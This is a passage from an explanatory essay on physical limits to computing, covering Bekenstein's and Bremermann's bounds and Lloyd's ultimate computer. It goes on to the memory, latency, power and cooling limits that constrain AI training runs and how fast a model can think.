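R is the radius of the region that holds the information, E is the energy inside it, c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The limit exists because quantum mechanics makes states that are too similar impossible to tell apart, so a region of limited size and energy has only a limited number of distinguishable states. By Sandberg's calculation, a proton can hold at most 44 bits. A one-kilogram, one-litre ball could hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

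Lloyd calculated what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if it came as close to these limits as known physics allows. It would store about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far fewer than Bekenstein's limit permits, and perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To do this, it would have to turn all its matter into energy. Its memory would be a plasma at over half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the total output of the sun.

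Lloyd's calculation for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times per second, a one-kilogram computer would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second without exploding.

| System | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain (one estimate) | 10¹⁵ |
| One H100 chip | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Very large data centre with a million H100s | 2 × 10²¹ |
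| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram turned entirely into energy | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

The table compares different kinds of operations, so only the large gaps mean much. The figure for ordinary matter also assumes almost perfectly reversible computing. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times as much power as humanity uses. But even without reversible computing, a one-kilowatt computer could erase 3.5 × 10²³ bits per second. So the physical limits allow machines with far more computing power than a brain, even on pessimistic assumptions.

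None of these machines could access all its stored information at once. Lloyd considers a computer with 10²³ bits of memory that can read 10¹² bits per second. Reading its memory from beginning to end would take over 3,000 years (Lloyd says about 10,000). Reading many parts in parallel would help, but the results would then have to travel between the parts. In Lloyd's exploding computer, each bit could change about ten billion times while a signal crossed from one side to the other, so even a one-litre mind running at that speed would have to be a collection of separate parts.

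### Why no computer can try everything

W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, used Bremermann's limit to argue that exhaustive search fails even on problems that look modest. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit since the planet formed, would have processed about 10⁹² bits. A 20-by-20 square of lamps, each on or off, has more than 10¹²⁰ possible patterns. Even if the computer needed to process only one bit to check a pattern, it would have checked fewer than one in 10²⁸ of them.

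In all that time it could have checked every possible string of about 306 bits, or 38 letters of ordinary computer text. A computer a thousand times as powerful could check strings only ten bits longer. This is a serious problem for the idea that a strong enough mind could find the laws of physics from very little evidence. Even if the evidence is enough to single out a 1,000-bit law, no machine could find that law by testing every candidate, so it would need a good way to narrow the search.

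Cleverer search methods can get around this limit only when a problem has a pattern to exploit. They did so for finding the shortest route through many cities, but a randomly chosen 400-bit password has no such pattern.

### Moving data inside an AI system

AI developers run into other limits long before they reach any of these. An H100 chip can calculate much faster than its main memory can supply it with numbers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that the chip can do about 300 multiplications, each followed by an addition, in the time it takes to move one byte to or from memory. If a task needs fewer calculations per byte, the chip sits idle while it waits for data.

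Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. To multiply two square tables with n rows each, a chip does n³ multiplications but moves only 3n² bytes, at one byte per number. An H100 chip runs at full speed if the tables have about 900 rows or more. Spreading the work over more chips gives each one smaller tables, so each spends more of its time waiting for memory. The chips also have to exchange results.

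Memory speed also limits how fast a language model can think. The model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each one. If a model uses 50 billion one-byte parameters, a single H100 can write at most 67 tokens per second in one train of thought. The chip can work on many conversations at the same time, but that doesn't speed up any one of them.

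Splitting the model across many chips reduces the time spent waiting for memory but adds time spent waiting for messages between chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for the unavoidable delays in each multiplication and the exchange of results that follows. In a model that needs 200 multiplications in a row, these delays add up to 1.8 milliseconds per token, which limits it to about 550 tokens per second, very roughly 150 times as fast as a person talks. They think that cutting the delays to a tenth may be the most anyone can achieve without a major change of technology. Even then, the model would fall well short of Bostrom's factor of 10,000.

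Most of the delay comes from the hardware and software that start each calculation and pass on its results, so it can be reduced. The speed of light is not the main cause, since light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds. Some chips keep the whole model in fast memory beside the processors. In speculative decoding, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once.

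### How large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mainly asked how large a training run could get if it had to finish within three months. They measured its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. With H100s and the methods of 2024, they estimated that chips would start to spend a lot of time waiting for data at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That was roughly a hundred times larger than the largest run at the time, and developers would reach it in about three years at the rate runs were growing. Beyond about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, delays would make it impossible to finish in time, however many chips developers bought.

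The second limit exists because some steps in training have to wait for others. A model learns from a batch of text, updates its parameters, and only then starts on the next batch. For each batch, the calculation has to pass through every layer of the model and back. With 400 multiplications in a row at 9 microseconds each, a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows about 2.2 billion batches in three months. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model can learn from about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. A common rule for efficient training is to use 20 tokens per parameter, so the model can have at most about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training needs about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

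The limit therefore depends on how the developers train the model as well as on the hardware.

| Change | Training size at which chips start to lose much time |
|---|---|
| None (H100 chips, 2024 methods) | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fastest links between all chips, not just groups of eight | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both of these | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Same hardware, but batches that grow much faster with model size | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

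Larger batches help the most because they let more of the work happen at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that last figure rather optimistic, because beyond a certain batch size, extra text teaches the model very little. Money may run out first, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

Since then, Nvidia's Blackwell systems have raised the number of chips connected by its fastest links from eight to 72, which is a step towards the third row of the table. But each chip's calculating speed and memory bandwidth both rose by a factor of about 2.5, so it still has to do about 300 multiplications per byte to stay busy. Developers also now use much more of their computing power to let models attempt problems and learn from the results. Many copies of a model can work separately, with little traffic between them, so the 2024 estimates apply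 less directly to this kind of training.

Communication between chips can still limit AI systems in 2026. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of AI hardware, includes a "Locality Wall", which a system hits when its chips need to exchange more data than the network's layout allows. By contrast, feeding text into a language model during training typically takes less than a megabyte per second. The machine moves millions of times as much data between its memory and processors as it receives from outside.

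Power is the other practical limit. A million H100s use 700 megawatts, which is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor, and cooling them takes more. Cooling also conflicts with the need to keep a fast mind small. A solid ball produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only from its surface. By Sandberg's formula, a ball that produced as much heat per litre as a brain would pass 700 degrees Celsius once its radius exceeded about 12 metres. Pipes and radiators would allow a larger machine, but they take up space and push the processors further apart.

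### A mind the size of a planet

Physics allows a mind the size of a planet. Sandberg calculates that a solid ball of diamond could have a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, larger than the Earth's, before its own weight crushed it. Light would cross it in 0.065 seconds, so by his measure it could think as one mind at human speed. At 10,000 times human speed it couldn't, whatever it was made of, because the same delay would be equivalent to about 11 minutes for a human.

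A mind the size of a building 300 metres wide would have to give up much less. It could think as one mind at up to 100,000 times human speed by the same measure, or 1,000 times if it needed as many internal crossings as a brain. No current hardware comes close to the first figure for a single train of thought, but the speed of light doesn't rule it out. If the estimate for the brain is right, a million H100s in that building would have as much raw computing power as two million brains, though that doesn't mean anyone knows how to turn it into a mind.

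Suppose such a mind were in Ohio and ran at 1,000 times human speed. A signal from an earthquake sensor in Japan could reach it in about 0.035 seconds, a delay that would seem like 35 seconds to the mind but would be too short for a person to notice.
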